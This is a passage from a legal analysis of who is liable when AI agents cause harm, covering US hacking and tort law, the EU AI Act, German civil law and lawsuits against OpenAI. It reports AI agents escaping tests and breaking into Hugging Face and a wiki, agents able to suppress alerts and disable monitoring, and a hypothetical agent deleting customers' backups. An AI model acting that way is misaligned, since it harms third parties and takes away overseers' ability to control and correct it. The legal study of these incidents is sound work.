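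The doctrine only determines who is liable for an offence that a legislature has already created without a mental element, and no hacking law creates such an offence. Even the offence in (a)(5)(C) of the CFAA, which requires no fault about the damage, requires intentional access.

Courts are unlikely to fill the gap by dropping the CFAA's intent requirements. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force range, believing that the Air Force had abandoned them, and sold them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for taking government property. For crimes that grew out of theft, it assumed that Congress meant to require intent even where the statute didn't mention it. Hacking is much closer to theft and trespass than to regulatory offenses such as selling bad eggs.

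In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man was charged with possessing an unregistered machine gun because his rifle could fire automatically. The Court required proof that he knew it could, partly because it considered a possible ten-year sentence too harsh for an offence that requires no fault. Some CFAA offences carry the same maximum. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Court required proof that doctors charged over opioid prescriptions knew or intended that the prescriptions were unauthorised. *Ruan* interpreted a different statute from the CFAA, but the ruling makes it harder to argue that someone can commit a serious crime without knowing that their conduct is unauthorised.

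Congress can also punish ordinary carelessness. The Clean Water Act makes negligent pollution a crime. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a railway supervisor who had left an oil pipeline unprotected at a work site. A digger hit it while he was at home. An operator whose AI agent opens the wrong valve at a chemical plant could be in a similar position.

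### Fines under the EU AI Act

Article 101 of the EU AI Act also covers negligence. It lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models for breaching their duties "intentionally or negligently". *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that this power took effect on 2 August 2026 and that the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

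These administrative fines punish a provider for breaching its own duties, whether or not the breach damages anyone's data. For example, providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The hosting company in the backup example does not provide such a model. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission's warnings to providers create no new duties for businesses that build someone else's model into their products.

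On 7 September, two days after OpenAI publicly admitted that its agents had used DseWiki, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from the company. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report arrived, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*. The date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known of the incident for weeks. The wiki case led OpenAI to concede that it needed to improve how it reports incidents, according to Euronews' *Abtrünnige OpenAI-Agenten kapern deutsches Wiki* (2026). On 11 September, Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

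The Commission has so far mostly asked questions. It sent requests for information to more than 30 providers in August, and further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

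ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen described requests for information as the first step and said investigations could follow. Several news outlets have nonetheless called this an investigation. She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. By late November, the Commission had not announced a fine.

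Any fine would raise the question of whether the Act applies to models in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The lawyers' argument has some merit for OpenAI's unreleased research model, because the Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released when Sol agents joined the break-in.

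The dates are also an obstacle. The providers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, after both the last known DseWiki edits and the Hugging Face break-in. Punishing OpenAI for those events would risk being retroactive. A report that was still overdue in August 2026 would be a safer basis for a fine, although it is doubtful whether filling a hobby wiki with links is a "serious incident" under the Act. Any misleading answers to the Commission's autumn questions would be safer still, because Article 101 allows separate fines for them.

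### Guilt and deterrence

All the European fines described here require at least negligence. Germany could not go further and adopt the rule in *Park* as criminal law, because its constitution allows punishment only for personal guilt. Personal guilt, as Gleß and Weigend explain, means that the offender could have avoided the wrong with reasonable effort. The Federal Constitutional Court derives the principle from human dignity and has held that not even a constitutional amendment can remove it.

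The reasons for this principle also hold outside Germany. A court that convicts someone declares that they did wrong, which is false if they took every reasonable precaution. Imprisoning people for bad luck is also unjust, and if courts convict blameless people often enough, people will no longer see a conviction as much of a condemnation.

Defenders of strict criminal liability reply that it deters. Prosecutors can rarely prove what a particular executive in a large company knew, so if liability depends on knowledge, executives have a reason not to find out what their AI agents are doing. If they are liable either way, they gain nothing from ignorance and have a reason to monitor the agents. Executives can also decide what an agent is allowed to access, while the people whose files it may delete can do little to protect themselves.

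Much of this reply supports a negligence standard equally well. A court can find that leaving out existing monitors was careless without knowing what an executive had read. Strict liability also covers cases where reasonable care would not have prevented the damage, and in those cases the threat of punishment can only persuade people to give up the activity. That may be desirable for a very dangerous test, but a duty to pay for all the damage would have a similar effect without convicting a careful person of a crime.

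Strict criminal liability could also discourage companies from reporting escapes. Much of what the public knows about the 2026 break-ins comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and their executives would have had less reason to publish it if they had risked prison for every escape.

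## Can victims in the United States recover without proving intent?

Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, requires less than criminal law. An American court can order a company to pay for harm it caused by carelessness, and for some kinds of harm the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. For victims of AI agents, the main difficulty is often the type of loss rather than the defendant's state of mind. Most have lost only data, working time or money, and American courts are much more reluctant to compensate those losses than injuries or damage to physical property.

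### The civil claim in the CFAA

Since 1994, section 1030(g) of the CFAA has allowed "any person who suffers damage or loss by reason of a violation" to sue (quoted in an article in the New York Law Journal). "Person" includes companies. A plaintiff can seek compensation and an injunction, and must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

The plaintiff also has to show one of five kinds of harm. The usual one is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and the others include physical injury and a threat to public health or safety. Hugging Face would probably meet the $5,000 threshold, but the people who cleaned up DseWiki might not, since sixty hours at $50 an hour is $3,000. The statute lets only the federal government add up losses from a related series of attacks on several computers. An agent that does $1,000 of damage to each of a thousand small firms could therefore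 leave none of them with a claim.

A victim suing under the CFAA must show that the defendant violated it with the same state of mind that a prosecutor would have to prove, although the standard of proof is lower. According to Thomson Reuters' *Key Issues in Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) Civil Litigation* (2018), plaintiffs commonly rely on the provisions about unauthorised access to information, access with intent to defraud, and harmful transmissions. All of these require intent in some form. Hugging Face would have to persuade a jury that OpenAI more likely than not intended the agents to get in.

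A company can be liable for a break-in that it ordered someone else to carry out. Internet Library, a collection of case summaries, describes a 2005 ruling that let the brokerage Charles Schwab pursue a claim against another firm. Schwab alleged that a former employee had downloaded its trade secrets at the request of that firm, which later hired him. The ruling would help against a company that sends its AI agent into a rival's server, but it does not help Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI is known to have given such an order.

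### From floppy disks to AI agents

The last sentence of section 1030(g) bars claims for "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". Congress added that sentence in 2001, after a lawsuit about laptops.

Ethan Shaw and Clive Moon sued Toshiba and the chip maker NEC Electronics on behalf of a large class of laptop owners, alleging that faulty code in the chip controlling the floppy-disk drive could corrupt files without warning. They relied on the offence of knowingly transmitting code and so intentionally causing damage, which is now (a)(5)(A). The companies thought this offence was meant for people who send out viruses, and asked the court to dismiss the claim before trial. Judge Heartfield (1999) refused in *Shaw v. Toshiba America Information Systems, Inc*. He read the law to mean that a company can "transmit" harmful code by shipping a computer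 that contains it. Toshiba settled about two months later for roughly $2.1 billion, and owners of other brands also began to sue. Nearly all software has faults, so the industry had good reason to want the law changed.

Whether the exclusion protects a company that runs an AI agent depends on which mistake the victim complains about. Rewarding a model during training for probing nearby systems looks like software design, and building a test environment with a security hole may be design too. Leaving monitors off, letting an agent delete files and restarting a test after an escape are decisions about how to use software. In the backup example, the exclusion would protect the developer against a complaint that it had trained the agent badly. It would protect the hosting company only if a court treated the instruction "cut storage cost" as software design, and under that reading anyone who types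 a request would be designing software.

The exclusion has little effect because the CFAA gives victims of mere negligence almost no remedy anyway. It might matter if a developer installed a badly written update on a customer's server without permission, since section 1030(a)(5)(C) requires no fault regarding the damage. The exclusion applies only to claims under section 1030(g), so it does not affect ordinary negligence law.

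### Duty and breach

Negligence is mostly a matter of state law. The plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and a loss of a kind that courts compensate.

Duty is the easiest of these to establish in California, where section 1714 of the Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. A company can owe this duty to someone it has never dealt with, just as a driver owes it to a pedestrian they don't know. Courts hesitate to require one person to protect another from a stranger's crime, but the intruder at Hugging Face was OpenAI's own software.

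For breach, lawyers often use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

*B < P × L*.

Suppose each full run of the hosting company's agent has a 3 per cent chance of deleting archives that customers still need, and replacing their contents would cost the customers $1.2 million. The expected loss is 0.03 × $1,200,000, or $36,000 per run. The company could delay every deletion by a month, which would catch four out of five mistakes. It could also have staff ask the customer about each archive, which would catch nearly all the mistakes but take about a thousand hours.

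| Precaution | Cost per run | Expected loss it prevents | Negligent to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month's delay before a deletion becomes final | $5,000 | $28,800 | Yes |
| Asking about each archive, with no delay in place | $40,000 | At most $36,000 | No |
| Asking about each archive as well as delaying | $40,000 | At most the remaining $7,200 | No |

The delay would be worth its cost even if the chance of a bad deletion were only about half a per cent, so arguing that the chance was 1 per cent rather than 3 would not help the company.

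Juries rarely see such exact numbers, and for a new hacking agent both *P* and *L* are guesses. The formula is still useful when *B* is very small. OpenAI could have run its existing monitors at little cost, so almost any plausible estimate of the danger would have justified running them. The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. A jury may treat a company's policies as evidence of what reasonable care required, although the law can require more or less than the policies do.

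A developer can be negligent even if other laboratories test their models in the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that the crews would have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry's practice can fall short of reasonable care.

### Would the precaution have worked?

A victim in an American civil trial could normally prove causation by showing a 60 per cent chance that another week of testing would have revealed that the agent tended to delete old archives, provided the company would have acted on the finding, because causation need only be more likely than not. A 60 per cent chance is too low for a German conviction.

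Hugging Face would start with unusually good evidence on this point, because OpenAI itself estimated that its later monitoring would have raised the alarm in time. OpenAI could reply that an alarm helps only if someone responds in time. It might also argue that the agents in July could have suppressed the alerts or disabled the monitoring. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's report in early October that agents inside the company had been able to do both. That argument would be risky, because OpenAI also has to show that its tests were reasonably safe.

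The victim's own carelessness can also reduce the damages. If a jury thinks a customer was 20 per cent to blame for keeping its only backup with one provider, the customer recovers $80,000 of a $100,000 loss.

### Lost data and purely economic loss

In most states, people generally can't recover in negligence for a purely economic loss, meaning a financial loss that doesn't result from injury to them or damage to their property. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses near a Los Angeles-area well that had leaked gas for almost four months. The businesses lost customers when thousands of residents moved out, but they could not recover their lost income in negligence. One accident can cause financial losses throughout a region, and the court saw no workable way to decide who should be paid.

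An AI agent that shut down a large cloud provider would cause the same problem on a larger scale. The provider's customers and their suppliers would lose sales, but very few of them would suffer physical damage to their property.

Whether the customers in the backup example can recover depends largely on whether deleted data count as damaged property. American courts have addressed this question mainly in insurance disputes, and they have disagreed. A federal court in Arizona held in 2000 that a power cut had physically damaged a distributor's computers by wiping their programming. In a 2003 dispute between AOL and its insurer, a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property. Under that view, the customers have lost only money.

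The hosting company's customers have a contract with it, and courts prefer to leave financial losses between contracting parties to the contract. Hosting contracts often limit liability to the fees the customer has paid. If the cap is a year's fees, a customer who pays $200 a month gets at most $2,400 for records that may cost $50,000 to reconstruct.

Hugging Face's costs were largely for investigating the intrusion and rebuilding machines, and OpenAI could argue that these were purely economic losses. That argument seems weak because OpenAI's agents had run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face could not trust those servers until it rebuilt them. The fear of endless claims is also a weak reason to deny recovery when the plaintiff owns the machines that were attacked. It would be a stronger reason to deny recovery to a business that lost a day's sales because a service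 on Hugging Face was unavailable.

### Is an AI agent a defective product?

Sellers are strictly liable for defective products, but how careful they were can still matter when the defect is in the design. If one bottle in a million leaves the factory with a cracked neck, the seller is liable for the injury however good its inspections were. An agent that deletes backups usually has no manufacturing defect of this kind, because it is the same as every other copy the developer sells. The customer has to show that the design itself is defective. In many states this requires proof that a reasonable alternative design was available, which involves much of the same argument as proving that the developer was careless.

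California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused an injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This would help plaintiffs when only the developer knows how it trained the agent.

Courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations. Florida's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists strict liability, negligence and public nuisance among the claims.

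Product liability law fits the Hugging Face case poorly because OpenAI had not put its internal research model on the market. It had released GPT-5.6 Sol, but the Sol agents that joined the break-in were part of an internal test and had weaker safeguards than the version customers buy. The economic loss rule also applies to product claims, so even a buyer of a defective agent may recover little for lost files.

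### Abnormally dangerous activities

Someone who blasts rock near a town has to pay for the damage even if they laid the charge perfectly. This rule covers "abnormally dangerous activities". Section 20 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of tort law, defines these as activities that are not in common usage and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Californian courts still use the six factors in the second *Restatement*, which also include whether the activity's value to the community outweighs its dangers.

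Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should apply strict liability to the training and use of advanced AI systems. He thinks negligence law holds developers to too low a standard. A plaintiff has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, but nobody yet knows a precaution that makes a very capable system reliably safe. A developer could therefore take reasonable care and still expose the public to a serious risk. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm even if no court could say exactly what it had done wrong, which would give it a reason to invest in safety research or to wait.

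The main legal objection to strict liability comes from *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). A tank car had leaked a toxic chemical in a rail yard near Chicago, and the clean-up cost almost $1 million. Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, refused to make the chemical's shipper strictly liable, because tank cars do not leak if people maintain and inspect them properly. He reasoned that negligence is an adequate rule when care can prevent the accident.

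Stronger evidence that monitors would have stopped the agents makes Weil's theory harder to apply to Hugging Face, because the test then looks less like blasting. Weil's argument is more persuasive for systems that nobody can control even with every known safeguard, and it may well suit later models better than those of July 2026. The rule also requires physical harm, and harm to data or finances doesn't count, so it would fit an agent that opened a dam much better than one that copied a dataset.

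Weil also worries about disasters so large that no company could pay for them. The threat of a $100 billion judgment does not deter a firm worth $10 billion as much as it should, since the firm can lose only what it has. He therefore wants courts to add punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to a disaster. Suppose one such accident in 10,000 becomes a $100 billion catastrophe, and the other 9,999 do about $1 million of damage each. Adding $10 million to each smaller award would make developers pay roughly the expected cost of the catastrophe in advance.

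Current law would probably not allow this. California permits punitive damages only for oppression, fraud or malice, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. But the problem Weil describes is real. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

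Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), note that legal rules about intent don't work for software, which has no intentions. They propose holding the people and companies that design and use the software to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability. Their best argument is that a company that owes less care for its software than for its staff can lower its legal risk by replacing the staff with software. Ohm's comparison with an employee showed the same incentive.

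That argument is convincing for negligence, which already uses an objective standard. It is weaker for statutes that say "knowingly" or "intentionally", because a court that read those words as "carelessly" when the defendant had used AI would be rewriting the statute. A company could also object that an objective standard needs a benchmark, and that nobody has much experience yet of what reasonable care with a thousand hacking agents looks like. Courts faced the same problem with early cars and aeroplanes, and juries still managed to decide what reasonable care required.

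### AB 316 removes one excuse

California has taken a more modest approach to substitution since 1 January 2026. AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue in their defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

In the backup example, neither the hosting company nor the developer can defend itself by saying that nobody told the agent to delete anything and that the agent chose to do so. But the section expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The company may still argue that the customer should have kept a second copy, or that no reasonable person would have expected the deletion.

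A defendant cannot argue that the agent did it by itself, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen that the agent would do it. The two arguments are similar enough that a good defence lawyer will recast the first as the second. The law probably matters most where a defendant would otherwise argue that the agent's decision was an independent event that broke the chain of causation.

AB 316 does not create a new claim or remove anything the plaintiff has to prove. A plaintiff suing for negligence must still prove duty, breach, causation and a compensable loss, and one suing under a statute that requires knowledge must still prove knowledge. A company that says it did not know is denying part of the claim, not blaming the software. Alston & Bird add that AB 316 has no effect on federal criminal law.

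### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is relying on AB 316 in its September suit against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. It mainly alleges that OpenAI violated the state's computer-access law, section 502 of the California Penal Code. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which quotes the complaint at length, reports that LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking or using data and introducing a "computer contaminant".

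Section 502 gives victims a civil claim without the CFAA's $5,000 threshold, but only an owner or lessee of the computers or data can bring it. Hugging Face has indicated that it won't sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), and LASST says it isn't aware of having been hacked.

LASST therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A breach of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" practice. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property through the practice, and LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to explain the incident to regulators, civil society and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the association's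 staff had spent 200 to 250 hours helping doctors respond to an insurer's policy. OpenAI can answer that those doctors were the association's members and that the policy affected them directly, whereas explaining AI incidents is the normal work of a group like LASST. This objection is serious and could end the case before the court considers AI agents.

If the case survives, LASST will still have to satisfy the "knowingly" requirement in section 502. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges both that the agents themselves "knowingly" entered Hugging Face and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the entry "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

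The agents' written reasoning supports the first version, since some wrote that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". But to accept it, a court would have to treat a program's knowledge as OpenAI's, and the federal judges in *Amazon v. Perplexity* called an AI agent a tool. A California court interpreting California law need not follow them, though it would want a reason not to. AB 316 does not provide one, because it limits what a defendant may argue and does not address whose knowledge counts.

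For the second version, LASST points out that OpenAI took the compromised internal service offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. This is good evidence that someone took a risk, but it doesn't show that anyone suspected a break-in at another company and took steps to avoid finding out. Internal messages could show that, and LASST can demand them if the case goes forward.

LASST also calls OpenAI's practices "unfair", arguing that the company makes others bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. This is probably the better claim. Courts disagree about the test for unfairness, but under one version they weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. That version doesn't require anyone to have known that an agent would enter Hugging Face.

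LASST seeks an injunction, not damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI, among other things, from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through AI agents. This is a weak safeguard because OpenAI says nobody there knew about the July break-in while it was happening, so a repeat of the same events might not breach the order. A ban on running hacking tests without monitors would be a stronger safeguard. OpenAI rejects the suit and points to the steps it has taken since July.

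### California v. OpenAI

The state's own suit of 16 November avoids several of these problems. The attorney general can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything, and neither of his two claims requires proof that anyone at OpenAI intended or knew of a particular break-in.

Part of the first claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, concerns OpenAI's public statements. The complaint alleges that the company assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, when it "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards from experimental models and missed signs of escape. A statement breaches this law if it is likely to deceive reasonable members of the public, even if the company believed it. OpenAI can argue that the statements were true when it made them, or were too general for anyone to rely on. The state also alleges, according to International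 Business Times, that OpenAI let its agents enter other people's systems without authorisation.

The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine for harm to the community as a whole, such as a factory's pollution of a river. In California, the state can base this claim on negligence as well as intentional conduct. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a nuisance verdict against three companies over lead paint in houses, but it required proof that the companies had actually known of the hazard when they promoted the paint. California alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, which is meant to satisfy even that stricter standard. Such knowledge is much easier to prove than knowledge of where a model will cause harm.

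The state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public. It argues that the possible harm to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, and it alleges in its complaint that "any product or service" relying on a computer or the internet could be at risk. OpenAI can reply that the Civil Code requires a public nuisance to affect a community or a considerable number of people "at the same time". Eighty separate escapes may look more like eighty private wrongs. The state would do better to stress the continuing danger the tests pose to everyone online than to count past victims.

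NPR reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta, at his press conference, compared AI models to cars and toys, which companies may not build or test without proper safeguards. The law behind that comparison is mostly negligence and product liability, and Bonta has not pleaded a claim under either.

The state asks for an injunction, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the injunction would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments. These measures match what went wrong much more closely than LASST's wording does.

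It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If a court counts each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is negligible for OpenAI. If it counts one violation for each person who received a misleading statement, a million recipients would mean $2.5 billion in penalties against a single defendant. Californian courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 an appeals court approved penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic implants.

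OpenAI's complaint that the state has singled it out may persuade a judge deciding on a fair penalty, but it is a weak defence to the nuisance claim. The state does not have to sue everyone who contributes to a nuisance, such as every polluter on a river, at the same time.

The title of the state's complaint lists abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief, although NPR writes that the state wants "monetary damages". None of the remedies in the title is compensation for the cost of the break-in. Hugging Face would receive nothing towards its forensic bills under either suit. Its best route to compensation would be a negligence claim of its own, which it has chosen not to bring.

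The state's case could still help other victims by bringing out evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI has so far answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

### Florida and the five laboratories

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, before the break-in. In late September he asked for a temporary injunction and added the agents' hacks to his reasons. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that he wants the court to stop the defendants from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Compensation law rarely imposes such restrictions, and a judge may hesitate to put a whole research programme under outside supervision before a trial.

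On 12 November, four non-profit organisations, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. One of their lawyers is Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder. The organisations allege further incidents, among them a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, and that the companies know of no reliable method to control their systems. Proving that last allegation would meet the condition that Posner found missing in the leaking tank car case. But they sued under the Unfair Competition Law and ask only for an injunction, so the court may never have to decide whether advanced AI is abnormally dangerous.

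## Can victims in Germany and the EU recover without proving intent?

A German court can order a careless company to pay for damage its AI agent did, and from 9 December 2026 Germany will make developers strictly liable for some harm done by defective AI systems. But German tort law mostly protects particular rights, such as health and property, and it is uncertain whether lost data fall under any of them.

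Suppose the hosting company in the backup example also stores a private customer's family photographs and tax papers. The agent deletes her only copies, along with the order records of a business customer that sells machine parts.

Both customers have a contract with the hosting company, which gives them their best claim. Under section 280 of the German Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB), a party that breaches a contract must pay for the loss unless it proves it was not at fault. The hosting company would find this difficult, because it let the agent delete archives without human approval. Contract claims also cover purely financial losses. The company's standard terms may limit its liability, but they can't exclude it for gross negligence towards consumers, and courts apply similar limits to contracts between businesses.

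If an escaped agent breaks into a company's servers, the company usually has no contract with the agent's operator, so it has to rely on tort law.

### Are deleted data damaged property?

Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code requires anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or "other right" to pay for the resulting damage. The list does not include purely financial loss. Property means ownership of physical objects, and data are not physical.

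The higher regional courts in Karlsruhe (1995) and Oldenburg (2011) avoided this problem by treating lost data as property damage to the disk, because deleting a file changes the disk's physical state. The regional court in Konstanz disagreed in 1996. The first view is more convincing, since a disk without its contents is of much less use to its owner. But it protects only the disk's owner, which in the backup example is the hosting company. Some scholars would count a person's interest in their own data as an "other right", which would help both customers, but the BGH has not settled the point.

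Courts also protect established business operations as an "other right", but only against interference directed at the business itself. In 1958 the BGH refused to compensate a factory whose production stopped when an excavator cut a power cable, because the cable could have supplied anyone. In 1964 it compensated a poultry farmer after a power cut ruined the eggs in his incubator, because the eggs were his property. The business customer in the backup example is in a position closer to the factory's, since the agent deleted large old archives regardless of whose they were.

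A company that owns the affected machines has a stronger claim. Suppose an AI laboratory's agents break into a platform that owns its servers in Frankfurt, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the platform has to rebuild the servers. German law would normally apply because the damage occurred in Germany.

In a 1970 case, a collapsed wall had blocked a canal and trapped a ship. The BGH held that the shipowner could claim for interference with his property, although the ship was intact, because he could not use it as a ship. It allowed no claim for barges that could no longer get in. By the same reasoning, the platform could claim for servers it had to take out of use, but its customers probably couldn't claim for the site being offline. Copied datasets are harder to treat as damaged property, because the originals remain. The platform could also argue that the agents interfered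 with its business, because they chose it as a target.

### Keeping a source of danger safe

The victim must also prove negligence. German courts hold that anyone who creates or maintains a source of danger has a duty to take reasonable precautions to protect others (*Verkehrssicherungspflicht*). Someone who digs a pit beside a footpath has to fence it, even if they don't expect anyone in particular to fall in. A laboratory that tests hacking agents likewise has to contain and monitor them, and leaving its existing monitors switched off would be strong evidence of a breach.

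However, facts are harder to prove in a German civil court than in a US one. The court must normally be certain enough to silence reasonable doubts, even if it cannot exclude them. A 60 per cent chance that another week of testing would have revealed the agent's tendency to delete archives would usually be too low, as it would be in a criminal trial.

In the fowl pest case of 1968, a farmer's chickens died after a vet gave them a contaminated vaccine. The BGH made an exception for claims against manufacturers: once a victim shows that a defective product caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault. This could help victims, including companies, who sue the developer of a defective agent, but they still have to prove the defect and the injury to a protected right.

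### A claim that leads back to intent

Section 823(2) seems to avoid the dispute over property. It makes a person liable for breaching a statute that protects others, and lawyers generally regard section 303a, the offence of altering or deleting data, as such a statute. Section 303a protects the data itself, so it doesn't matter who owns the disk.

But the defendant must have met every element of the offence, including the mental element. A claim based on section 303a or 303b therefore requires at least conditional intent, even though the claimant wants only compensation. The staff who expected no deletions lacked that intent, as did a laboratory that believed its agents were contained. The claim could succeed in the variant where a manager read the report on the failed trial and accepted that customers would lose files again.

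By choosing not to punish the negligent deletion of data, the German legislature also limited compensation for it. If negligent deletion were a crime, a victim could probably claim under section 823(2) of the Civil Code without having to show that the data were property.

### Is an AI agent a helper?

Under section 831, a principal must pay for damage that a helper unlawfully causes while carrying out a task, even if the helper was not at fault. Courts presume that the principal was careless in choosing or supervising the helper, but the principal can escape liability by proving that it took proper care or that proper care would not have prevented the damage.

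Some scholars would apply this rule to AI agents by analogy. Civil law does not share criminal law's ban on analogies, so this is much less radical than treating an agent as a criminal's accomplice. The analogy is also fairly close, because an operator gives the agent a task and lets it choose the steps. The operator, who has the logs, would have to explain how it supervised the agent, so the victim would not have to reconstruct this from outside. A laboratory that had switched off its monitors would have great difficulty explaining its supervision.

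Opponents answer that section 831 is about people, who can follow instructions and whose character an employer can judge. Another objection is that operators might escape liability too easily, for instance by showing that they bought a well-reviewed agent from a reputable developer. This objection seems less serious, because a court could ask how the operator both chose and supervised the agent.

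Even if courts accepted the analogy, it would only change who has to prove carelessness. Tort law would still have to cover the type of damage, so customers whose archives were stored on someone else's disks would still face the dispute over whether it covers damage to data.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The new EU rules address this dispute for some victims. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable without fault and expressly treats software as a product, including cloud-based AI systems. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data. Germany has implemented it in a new Product Liability Act, published on 27 October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The Act applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December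 2026.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In the backup example, the private customer would argue that an agent sold for managing storage should not delete the only copy of a file without asking. The developer could blame the hosting company for setting the goal "cut storage cost", but a manufacturer must allow for reasonably foreseeable use, and this instruction is easy to foresee. A warning that the agent may delete files would not by itself make an unsafe design safe. The hosting company's carelessness would not reduce what the developer owes the customer.

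According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The developer does have a defence if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the developer itself knew. This defence might work for an entirely new kind of failure, but it would hardly work for lost backups, since there are already reports of agents deleting databases.

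The Act also makes the claim easier to prove. If a customer makes a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the customer need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. According to the preamble, someone suing over an AI system can show that proof is difficult without explaining how the system works.

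Speakers at a Bundestag hearing in April disagreed about how far disclosure should go. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the chambers of commerce wanted better protection for trade secrets, while the federation of consumer organisations wanted a right to information before any lawsuit. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor, doubted that Germany had the power to extend the disclosure duty to third parties. The Bundestag extended it anyway and added a procedure that lets an expert examine secret material.

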